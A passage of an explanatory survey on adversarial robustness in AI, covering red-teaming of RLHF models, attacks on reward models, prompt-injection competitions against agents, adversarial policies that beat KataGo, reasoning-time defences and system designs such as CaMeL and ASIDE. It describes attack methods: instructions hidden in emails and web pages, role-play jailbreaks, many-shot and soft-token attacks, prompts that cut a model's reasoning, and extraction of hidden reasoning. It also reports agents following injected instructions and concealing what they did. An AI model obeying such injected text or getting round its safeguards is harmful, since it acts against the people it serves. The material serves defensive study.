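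The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend with size. The version that chose among 16 replies was the hardest to attack overall, often because its replies were evasive. At 52 billion parameters, the RLHF model was about as hard to attack as that version.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks that size helps once a model has safety training, because the measure was not independent. The harmlessness score came from the same kind of preference model used to train the RLHF models. Participants' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size, but those ratings were unreliable too. Reviewers who reread 1,000 of the conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had worked, with an agreement score of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement.

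Ganguli and colleagues also trained each language model with a preference model of the same size. A 52-billion-parameter model therefore had a larger preference model as well as more parameters of its own, and either could explain the improvement. The participants also missed some attacks. The researchers got harmful replies from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, and this kind of attack doesn't appear in the data they released.

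### Reward models

Reward models, which score replies during RLHF, can also be attacked. If a reward model gives high scores to bad replies, a language model trained with it may learn to produce them. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested three sizes of a strong reward model that, as far as they knew, had received no adversarial training.

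One attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good reply and succeeded if the score went up. The others made small edits to a bad reply until it outscored the good one.

| Attack success rate | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |
| Simple edits to letters and words | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Edits guided by the model's gradient | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
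| Natural-looking word replacements | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |

The unrelated sentence worked about four times as often on the largest model as on the smallest, although it rarely worked on any of them. The 3-billion-parameter model was the most robust to the other attacks, so robustness did not steadily rise or fall with size. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the largest model started from a different release of Meta's Llama than the other two.

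Adversarial training had a clearer effect. Tamber and colleagues trained their own 3-billion-parameter reward model on examples with inserted sentences, which cut that attack's success rate from 2.33% to 0.03%. The same training reduced the success rate of simple edits only from 93.3% to 85.0%. Combining four kinds of adversarial training lowered the rate for simple edits to 62.7% and kept the protection against inserted sentences. Natural-looking word replacements, however, still worked 97% of the time. As in the experiments with Pythia, protection against one attack carried over only partly to others.

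Another of their tests shows that a short attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is. They trained a small text-search model against simple edits and compared it with a copy that had no adversarial training. In a limited search, attacks succeeded 72% of the time against the copy and 9% against the trained model. When the search could try up to 16 times as many edited texts, the rates rose to almost 100% and 78%, so the trained model was still harder to attack.

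### Agents in public competitions

Commercial models are much larger than the ones in these experiments, and their developers usually give them extensive safety training. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest test of such models in 2025, a public competition. The security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute offered $171,800 in prizes to people who could make AI agents break their rules. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated situations, such as one in which the agent was a medical assistant with access to other patients' records.

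More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules in every type of situation tested. Attacks hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page or log file, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

More capable models, as measured by scores on a test of graduate-level science questions, tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but the relationship was loose. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5, which the organisers describe as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o, was not correspondingly more robust. Letting models reason for longer before answering had mixed effects.

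The released models in these comparisons differ in training as well as size. OpenAI's o3 also joined the competition late, when participants may already have learned what worked, so the success rate of attacks on it may overstate its weakness. For both reasons, the results are poor evidence about the effect of size itself, but they are good evidence that using a more capable model didn't make an agent safe.

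The organisers also turned 4,700 successful attacks into a benchmark and tested 19 models on it. A single attempt made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of situations. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on models they weren't written for, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hadn't been in the competition.

### Results from 2026

Newer models have done better in some tests, but size and capability still don't explain differences in robustness well. In the 2026 competition from the opening section, Dziemian and colleagues collected over 271,000 attack attempts by 464 participants. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most robust of the 13 models to 8.5% for the least. They concluded that model family and training method mattered more than capability.

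That 17-fold difference is useful, but it doesn't stop a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, as in the earlier spam-filter example, a 0.5% success rate would give the attacker a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000. At 8.5%, at least one of 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. An attacker can therefore develop an attack against the most robust model and reuse it on others.

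About 3.2% of all attempts in the 2026 competition succeeded, close to the 3.4% in 2025. The similar rates don't rule out progress, because the rules had changed. All the 2026 attacks were hidden in material the agent read, which had been the more effective method in 2025, and an attack counted as a success only if the agent also concealed what it had done.

A low attack success rate does not always indicate robustness. In *INFUSE*, attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average across the models tested, but only 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *INFUSE* warns against reading the lower rate as a sign of robustness, because a spending limit cut that model's runs short. An agent that stops early has less opportunity to carry out an attacker's instructions.

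Repeated competitions could eventually show whether newer models are becoming more robust. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026. The organisers design the tasks to match what leading models can do at the time, which keeps the test realistic but makes the rounds harder to compare. To measure progress, they would also need to run the same older models against the new attacks.

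## More computation at answer time: search in Go and reasoning in language models

Developers can also use more computation after training, each time a model answers. A Go program can examine more continuations before it moves, and a language model can write more reasoning before it replies. This makes both harder to attack, sometimes much harder. But it helps little when the network initially misjudges the attacked input badly, and a language model also needs a clear rule to reason about.

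### How KataGo learns and searches

Go was one of Sutton's examples of search and learning overtaking human knowledge. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when the studies below attacked it, uses both. Its neural network takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program improves by playing against itself:

1. It chooses each move by search, using the current network.
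2. It records which moves the search favoured in each position and who won the game.
3. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network plays the next games.

Researchers count search in visits. Each visit follows one line of play to a position that the search hasn't examined yet, gets the network's estimate for it, and updates the averages for the moves that led there. At every step along the line, the standard rule picks the move $a$ with the highest

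$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the move's average estimate so far, $P(a)$ is the probability the network gives it, $N$ is the number of visits to the position, $n(a)$ is how many of those tried the move, and $c$ is a constant.

Both $Q$ and $P$ come from the network, so the network's errors carry over into the search. With $c=1$ and 100 visits, the second term for an untried move is 5 if the network gives the move a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 if it gives 0.001. After a million visits, that 0.01 rises to 1. Search can therefore find a move that the network overlooks, but it may take very many visits.

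### A weak program that beats a superhuman one

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. This required running the network but not seeing its parameters. The researchers trained the program first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and then against KataGo with more search.

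Their first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that let KataGo pass only when passing couldn't change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

The hand-written rule worked perfectly against the attack it was written for. But a new attacker, trained against the patched program, found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. This cyclic attack also worked against KataGo without the patch:

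| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, while the attacker used only 600 visits. The attacker's win rate is uncertain, since the 50 games played are consistent with a true rate from about 58% to 84%.

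More search made KataGo harder to beat. When its search grew about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 visits to 10 million, the attacker's odds of winning fell from 36:1 to about 2.6:1. If the odds kept falling by the same factor with each doubling of visits, cutting the attacker's win rate to 10% would take about 100 billion visits, or more than a year per move on the same hardware. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, but it agrees with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that search alone isn't a practical defence.

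The attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but reusing the attack takes almost none. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

Search and learning, the methods Sutton favours, produced both KataGo, the superhuman player, and the program that beat it. Wang and colleagues had expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit, because it ordinarily played so well and had already trained against an opponent.

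### Three attempts to fix KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, KataGo was beating the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

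In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others on later networks, training new attackers against each defence.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
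| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer kept adding hand-written positions as people found new versions of the cyclic attack, until these positions were used in a few tenths of a percent of the training games. Each time, a newly trained attacker found another version. One attacker used a new method, the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones where it seems able to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that capture. Training this attacker took 6% of the computation used to train KataGo.

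In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer explains that this rule almost never affects the result of ordinary games, and that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the rule. The mistake becomes visible within two or three moves, so extra search fixes it more easily than it fixes the cyclic weakness.

Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker and the rest were against itself. After nine rounds, KataGo lost a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. The final attacker, trained with 26% as much computation as KataGo, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much training computation as KataGo.

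Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. A developer can therefore defend against a known attack with relatively little computation, but preparing for unknown attacks also requires training the attackers.

All the superhuman Go programs known to be vulnerable used or probably used convolutional networks, whose small filters might not recognise a ring of stones that stretches across the board. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer and trained it through its own self-play. *Adversarial policies in Go* rates the resulting program just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. A cyclic attacker trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

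This rules out convolution as the sole cause of the weakness. It doesn't show that the two designs are equally robust, because the transformer was trained for 563 GPU-days and the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked was trained for over 15,000.

Combining the two designs may work better than either alone. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a ten-block convolutional network with one that replaced three of the blocks with transformer blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong human players. On 24 games from the earlier cyclic attacks, the mixed network reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.4% to 23.9%. But those attacks were made for KataGo, and the defences above also did well against old attacks. A better test would be to train an attacker against the mixed network.

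### Why the weakness survives

KataGo's developer thinks the main problem is the training data. Cyclic groups are rare in self-play, and they come in an enormous number of varieties, depending on the size of the ring, what is inside it and how many free points each group has. What the network learns about ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough to these groups. Any one attacker finds and exploits one or two of the network's flaws, leaving the rest undiscovered.

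That explanation fits all three results. Self-play can generate as many games as the developer's computing budget allows, but most are of the same kind, like adding more ImageNet photographs to a training set that has no sketches. A transformer trained on these games has the same gap in its training data, and adversarial training fills only the parts that attackers happened to find. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of the same program, but they didn't test this.

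Extra search also seems to have been more useful after adversarial training. *Beyond the Board* reports that 16 times as much search cut a cyclic attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network from 65% to 27%. About 240 times as much search had cut an attacker's win rate against the original network only from 97% to 82%. In the nine-round experiment, the separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. The comparison is rough because the attackers were different, and the 56% success rate against the May 2024 network shows that some attacks still work against heavy search.

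If the pattern is real, search and adversarial training complement each other. Adversarial training makes the network rate cyclic positions as risky enough for the search to examine them, and the search then calculates the moves.

### Reasoning in OpenAI's models

A Go program's search depends on the network's own estimate of who is winning. A language model can instead use extra computation to compare the text it has been given with an explicit instruction. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, and varied only how much the models reasoned before answering. They did no adversarial training for these tasks and didn't tell the models what kind of attack to expect.

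This was a matched comparison, but OpenAI's researchers were testing their own company's models, and others couldn't easily repeat the work.

In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic or mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker could fill with any text. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, one more than the correct answer, or seven times the correct answer. Other tasks involved forbidden requests, altered photographs, and web pages with hidden instructions.

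The researchers also varied the attacker's effort:

- A many-shot attack filled the passage with a long list of examples in which the model gave the attacker's answer.
- A second language model rewrote its attack after each failure, for up to 25 attempts.
- A "soft token" attack skipped words altogether and used gradients to optimise the numbers that represent the text inside the model. An ordinary customer couldn't do this, since it requires access to the parameters.

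On the mathematics tasks, longer many-shot attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. But when the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, a little more reasoning sometimes helped the attack at first, probably because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instructions. When the attack was hidden in a web page, its success rate also fell to zero in most settings.

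Reasoning also helped against soft tokens on nearly every task, but attacks with enough soft tokens still succeeded at the highest levels of reasoning tested.

More reasoning also made o1-preview harder for people to attack. Forty people who did not know how much the model was reasoning tried to get it to break its content rules. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other levels. Prompts from other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level, 30% at the next and about 20% at each of the top three.

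If the attempts were independent, each one would succeed about 9% of the time at the lowest level and 4.4% at the highest. The reduction is useful, but an attacker with 100 tries would still almost certainly succeed at least once. Both rates are far above the near-zero rates on the mathematics tasks.

### Why a clear rule matters

One recorded example shows how reasoning can defeat an attack. The model was told to ignore a passage containing 22 multiplication problems, each with the answer 42, and the real question was 66 × 53. In its written reasoning, the model considered continuing the pattern, then returned to the instruction to ignore the passage and worked out 3,498. The instruction determined which answer to give, and the extra steps gave the model a chance to apply it.

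Zaremba and colleagues list four things a model needs in order to respond safely to an attack:

1. It has to tell apart the sections of its input, such as instructions and data.
2. Someone has to have specified what it should and shouldn't do.
3. It has to know that specification.
4. It has to apply the specification to the case at hand, including cases unlike its training data.

Reasoning helps with the fourth. It can't supply a rule that nobody wrote, or settle a case that the rule leaves open.

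Forbidden requests often fall into this gap. The model refused to explain how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught, but gave a general account of plagiarism when asked how people had done so in the past. The automated judge counted this as a successful attack, although the researchers found nothing illegal in the answer. The attacking language model similarly removed the harmful purpose from a request until the answer no longer clearly broke a rule. More reasoning gave little protection against this.

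Part of that failure comes from the measurement, because the test can count a reasonable answer as an error, as with the altered horse that people no longer recognised as a horse. But there is also a real risk, because a person with bad intentions may still be able to use the information.

Reasoning did help against a set of 35 known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers applied them to 60 requests that clearly violated OpenAI's policies and scored the worst tenth of the replies. The scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. So reasoning can protect against harmful requests, but this depends on whether the attack disguises a clear violation or turns the request into something the policy doesn't clearly forbid.

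### Too little reasoning, or the wrong kind

An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made the model easier to attack. The prompt was much less effective on o1-preview. This attack is easy to notice because a developer can monitor for unusually short reasoning.

At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, and an attacker might be able to cause this on purpose. This is compatible with the main result, that asking for more reasoning improved robustness on average, because unusually long reasoning at a given setting may just mean that the model was struggling.

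The researchers don't claim to have found the best attacks, and earlier defences have often looked strong until someone found better attacks. In the 2025 agent competition described in the previous section, longer reasoning had mixed effects against human attackers.

### When others can see the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated part of the work on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Phi. They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its budget, they cut it off and asked for the final answer. If it tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

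More reasoning also helped the open models. When the researchers hid an unrelated instruction in a document, QwQ-32B ignored it about 35% of the time with the smallest reasoning budget and 75% with the largest. Its success at keeping a password secret rose from about 60% to 80%. The prompts explicitly prohibited following other instructions or revealing the secret, so there was again something definite to check. More reasoning made little difference on harmful requests.

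These results are based only on the final answer. When Wu and colleagues also counted forbidden material in the reasoning as a failure, the trend reversed. For a 14-billion-parameter version of R1, robustness to hidden instructions fell from about 90% with the smallest budget to below 20% with the largest.

They explain this with the same kind of calculation as in the spam-filter example, except that here the defender supplies the extra attempts. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something that should stay hidden, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

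How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A password or dangerous instructions in the visible reasoning are a real leak, even if the final answer withholds them. But someone who wants an agent to send an email gains nothing when the agent only writes about sending it. A model may even have to mention a hidden instruction to decide against following it. The fall from 90% to 20% is therefore a poor estimate of how much more often attacks would cause harm.

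Hiding the reasoning still leaves some risk. Some models can use tools while they reason, so an attack can take effect before there is a final answer to check. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make tool calls in their reasoning. As the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, one Phi model's robustness fell from 100% to about 87%. The models had no real tools, so this is only preliminary evidence. Attackers can also extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition, participants got each of two o1 models to reveal it at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

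### Whether robustness has to come first

Reasoning gave less protection when the attack was in an image. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that images altered to fool other models misled OpenAI's o1 vision model 46% of the time, and still 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. The paper proposes that extra computation helps more when the components of the attacked input resemble the training data, since a model can't apply a rule to an object it doesn't recognise.

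The researchers tested this on three related vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training, FARE had a little, and Delta2 had a lot. They gave each model 200 photographs with 30 possible labels, with and without an instruction to reason before answering. The attacked versions of the photographs came from attacks on other models.

| Model | Ordinary images, without and with reasoning | Attacked images, without and with reasoning |
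|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5%, 82.0% | 38.0%, 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5%, 71.0% | 56.0%, 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0%, 72.5% | 62.0%, 73.0% |

On attacked images, reasoning added 6.5 points for the model without adversarial training, 9.5 for the one with light adversarial training and 11 for the one with heavy adversarial training. The hypothesis predicts this order, but the difference between 6.5 and 11 points amounts to only nine photographs. McDonald and colleagues report no significant benefit for LLaVA-v1.5 because they used a strict significance threshold. Its gain would be significant at the more common threshold.

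Reasoning helped two much larger models without adversarial training only a little on attacked images. On a harder version of the test with 1,000 possible labels, accuracy rose from 13% to 18% for Qwen-2.5-VL-72B and from 27% to 27.5% for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B. So size didn't replace adversarial training, though these models also differ from the others in many other ways.

A second test used a stronger attack with full access to the model. The attacker could change each pixel of a picture by up to 64 brightness levels, and altered the picture until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as "cube" for a football. The researchers added computation crudely, by repeating a sentence in the prompt that stated the correct answer. They also told the model to trust the text over the image.

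| Model | Attack steps needed, no sentence | Attack steps needed, sentence repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The heavily trained model gained far more here. FARE also gained more when the attacker could change each pixel by only 16 levels, going from 18.8 steps to 27.2. This also fits the hypothesis, since smaller changes leave the image closer to the training data. But repeating a sentence that contains the answer is a poor substitute for reasoning. Some of the attacks on Delta2 also succeeded by making the ball really look like a cube, so it is less clear that the model was wrong.

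In the most convincing test, researchers changed one part of a single model. InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, gained little robustness from thousands of extra reasoning tokens. After the researchers gave its image-processing network light adversarial training, the same extra reasoning helped significantly. This is close to the matched comparison needed to test the hypothesis, though it covers only one model and one set of 200 images. The pattern in the Go results supports the same conclusion.

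### When extra computation is a general method

On tasks such as ignoring a marked passage, reasoning is close to a general method in Sutton's sense. Increasing the amount of reasoning, without tailoring it to the attack, helped against several kinds of attack, and further increases kept helping, at least within the range tested.

More computation at answer time doesn't fix a vague rule or a network that can't interpret the attacked input. Someone has to write a better rule or train the network on more relevant examples. Choosing those examples is the kind of human decision that Brooks said Sutton had overlooked. The developer also has to keep control of how long the model reasons and what it can reveal or do before it finishes.

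A developer pays for adversarial training once, but pays for extra reasoning on every answer, including answers to people who aren't attacking. If a company gets a million requests a month and 100 of them are attacks, doubling the reasoning doubles the cost of reasoning for all million requests. The attackers in the human test needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, and they would pay only for their own attempts.

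Zaremba and colleagues point out that the amount of reasoning can change from one request to the next, so the company can reduce this cost. A refund agent could answer a question about opening hours almost immediately and reason at length before issuing a refund. The saving depends on recognising risky requests, and an attacker will try to make them look routine.

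## Safeguards built into the system around a model

Extra reasoning gives a model more chances to notice an attack, but the outcome still depends on the model noticing it. A developer can also limit the damage in advance by controlling which text the model reads and what it can do afterwards. The strictest such design stops an attacker from adding steps to an agent's task, even if the attack would have fooled the model, but the agent completes fewer tasks. Newer models have become much harder to attack even without this design, and their developers' published results only partly explain why.

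### Why an email can act as an instruction

Suppose an assistant can read its owner's email, open files and send messages. The owner asks it to summarize the latest email, which is from a stranger and includes an instruction to forward the owner's files. The language model receives the request and the email as a single stream of tokens, and nothing in the structure of an ordinary network stops the stranger's words from steering the model just as the owner's do.

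In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by never treating a visitor's text as a command. Language models have no such barrier. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares them to a computer on which every instruction runs with full privileges. Developers can mark where an email begins and ends, or write in the prompt that it is only data, but the model has to learn to treat it that way and sometimes doesn't.

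Keeping instructions and data apart is also harder in an assistant than in a database. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) imagines asking an assistant to update a to-do list with the action items from Julia's latest email. The assistant has to identify the tasks in the email to list them, but it shouldn't start carrying them out.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

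Willison's 2023 proposal was to split the assistant into two models. One takes the owner's request and can use tools, while the other reads untrusted text and can't. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system called CaMeL on this idea and fixed a weakness in it. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request like this:

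1. A planning model sees the request and descriptions of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, and its answer has to have the form of an email address.
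4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted because it came from an email. These labels, called capabilities, record where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Anything the program derives from the data keeps the labels.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the rule for sending email. If the owner already trusts the address, the message goes out. Otherwise the owner has to approve it.

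An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the email. But the instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. This was the weakness in the two-model proposal, and the labels and rules in the last two steps deal with it.

CaMeL does not require either model to recognise an attack. Like the certified image classifiers described earlier, it gives a guarantee within stated limits.

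### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and 35 attacker goals, which combine into 949 tests. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) used it to compare defences with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They couldn't fully reproduce the results of one defence, CaMeL, so its figures are the published ones.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
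|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the owner's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Sanitiser (removes suspicious text) | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed 29 percentage points fewer tasks when there was no attack. It also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, or roughly four times as many tokens per completed task given the lower completion rate. *ToolFence* (2026), which describes a competing defence, reports that CaMeL ran much more slowly than simple filters because it may have to write a program, correct it after errors and call the quarantined model repeatedly.

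Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on what the agent can do. Suppose attackers target one task in 100. The figures in the table then imply that, for every 100 tasks, CaMeL prevents about 0.58 successful attacks but reduces the number of completed tasks by about 29. It is worth using if one successful attack does more harm than about 50 completed tasks do good. An assistant that only summarises newsletters probably doesn't meet that condition, but one that can transfer money could easily meet it.

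Many of the tasks lost under CaMeL fail because the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. Stronger models seem to do this better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on industrial tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers first had to add a description of each tool's output format, which takes some work but only once per tool.

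### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

CaMeL controls actions but doesn't ensure that what the owner reads is true. A hidden instruction could make the quarantined model write a false summary of an email, and the owner might act on it. Tallam and Miller (2025) also point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that the system trusts the owner's request. If someone tricks the owner into pasting in a malicious prompt, the planning model will base its plan on it.

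Private information can also escape indirectly, for instance through which steps a program skips or whether a rule blocked the program. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show that CaMeL's tracking misses some of these leaks. They built an alternative with a machine-checked proof that its labels follow the data. The proof still allows some leakage through whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks on an agent using this alternative succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, and the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its data-flow rules. Turning on those rules cut CaMeL's completion rate in half. Part of this loss therefore seems to come from how CaMeL enforces rules, and a better design might avoid it.

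Several secure agents can also form an insecure system. Peters-Gill and colleagues had one agent read a database and a coordinating agent pass a summary to a third agent, which could send messages. Each agent followed CaMeL's design correctly, but an instruction hidden in the database reached the third agent as part of its request. The third agent's planning model therefore treated the instruction as coming from the owner and added a step to its plan.

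Their solution is to pass untrusted data between agents through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with the separate channel. The researchers configured no data-flow rules in these tests, so the results don't cover attacks that only change the data inside an otherwise legitimate step.

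GPT-5.5 also scored 0% on AgentDojo without CaMeL. In a harder test described below, attackers got past the same model about a fifth of the time. A score of zero on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence of security. The stronger reason to trust CaMeL is that its interpreter cannot carry out a step that is not in the plan.

### Marking data inside the network

CaMeL leaves the language model itself unchanged. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, instead changed the network so that every token shows whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. A language model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. ASIDE keeps the usual embedding for instructions and rotates the embedding by 90 degrees for data, taking the numbers in pairs:

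$$(a,b)\mapsto(-b,a)$$

Rotating the pair (3, 1) by 90 degrees, for example, gives (−1, 3), which has the same length. The word "forward" therefore has one embedding in the owner's request and another in a stranger's email. The rotation adds no parameters, but the surrounding software has to identify which text is data, which is easy for an email program and harder for a general chatbot.

The researchers compared ASIDE with standard versions of six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They trained every version on the same 51,800 ordinary examples, without attacks or safety training. The standard versions also had markers and a prompt showing which part of the input was data. ASIDE lowered the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% for instructions hidden in text and from 15.3% to 8.8% for those hidden in code. On a harder benchmark, the rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral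 7B but hardly changed for Llama 2 7B. Usefulness stayed about the same.

One ASIDE model followed almost twice as many hidden instructions when researchers restored the instructions' ordinary, unrotated embeddings. This is good evidence that the rotation caused the improvement. An earlier design, which marks data by adding a learned set of numbers to each embedding, helped very little on average. The rotation, a fixed rule chosen by people, did better here than the learned one, although more training might narrow the gap.

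Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges and attacks from standard benchmarks. They also started from models without safety training, so the gain could be smaller in a commercial model that already resists most of these attacks.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train an ordinary network to prioritise instructions from some sources over others. An email assistant would follow its developer's rules first, then its owner's requests, and wouldn't follow instructions contained in an email. *The Instruction Hierarchy* was the first work to train a model this way. It used GPT-3.5, three levels of priority and artificial examples of conflicting instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises violations of the top levels more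 heavily during training.

People choose the ranking, and the model learns to apply it. More computation can produce more conflicts for the model to learn from. OpenAI now produces such conflicts with GPT-Red, a model that searches for successful attacks. This is a form of the adversarial training described earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newest model resisted 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks, up from 96.23%.

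The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18, but roughly one attack in 480 still worked. Willison argues that even blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. A ranking also doesn't specify how much a low-ranked source may influence the result. The model shouldn't follow orders in Julia's email, but it should still use the email to decide what goes on the to-do list.

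### Screening text on the way in and out

Another option is a separate model that checks text before the agent reads or sends it. The detector in the table above let through only 8% of attacks, but it halved the number of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack. The sanitiser removes suspicious instructions and passes on the rest. It stopped every attack, and the agent completed far more tasks with it than with CaMeL.

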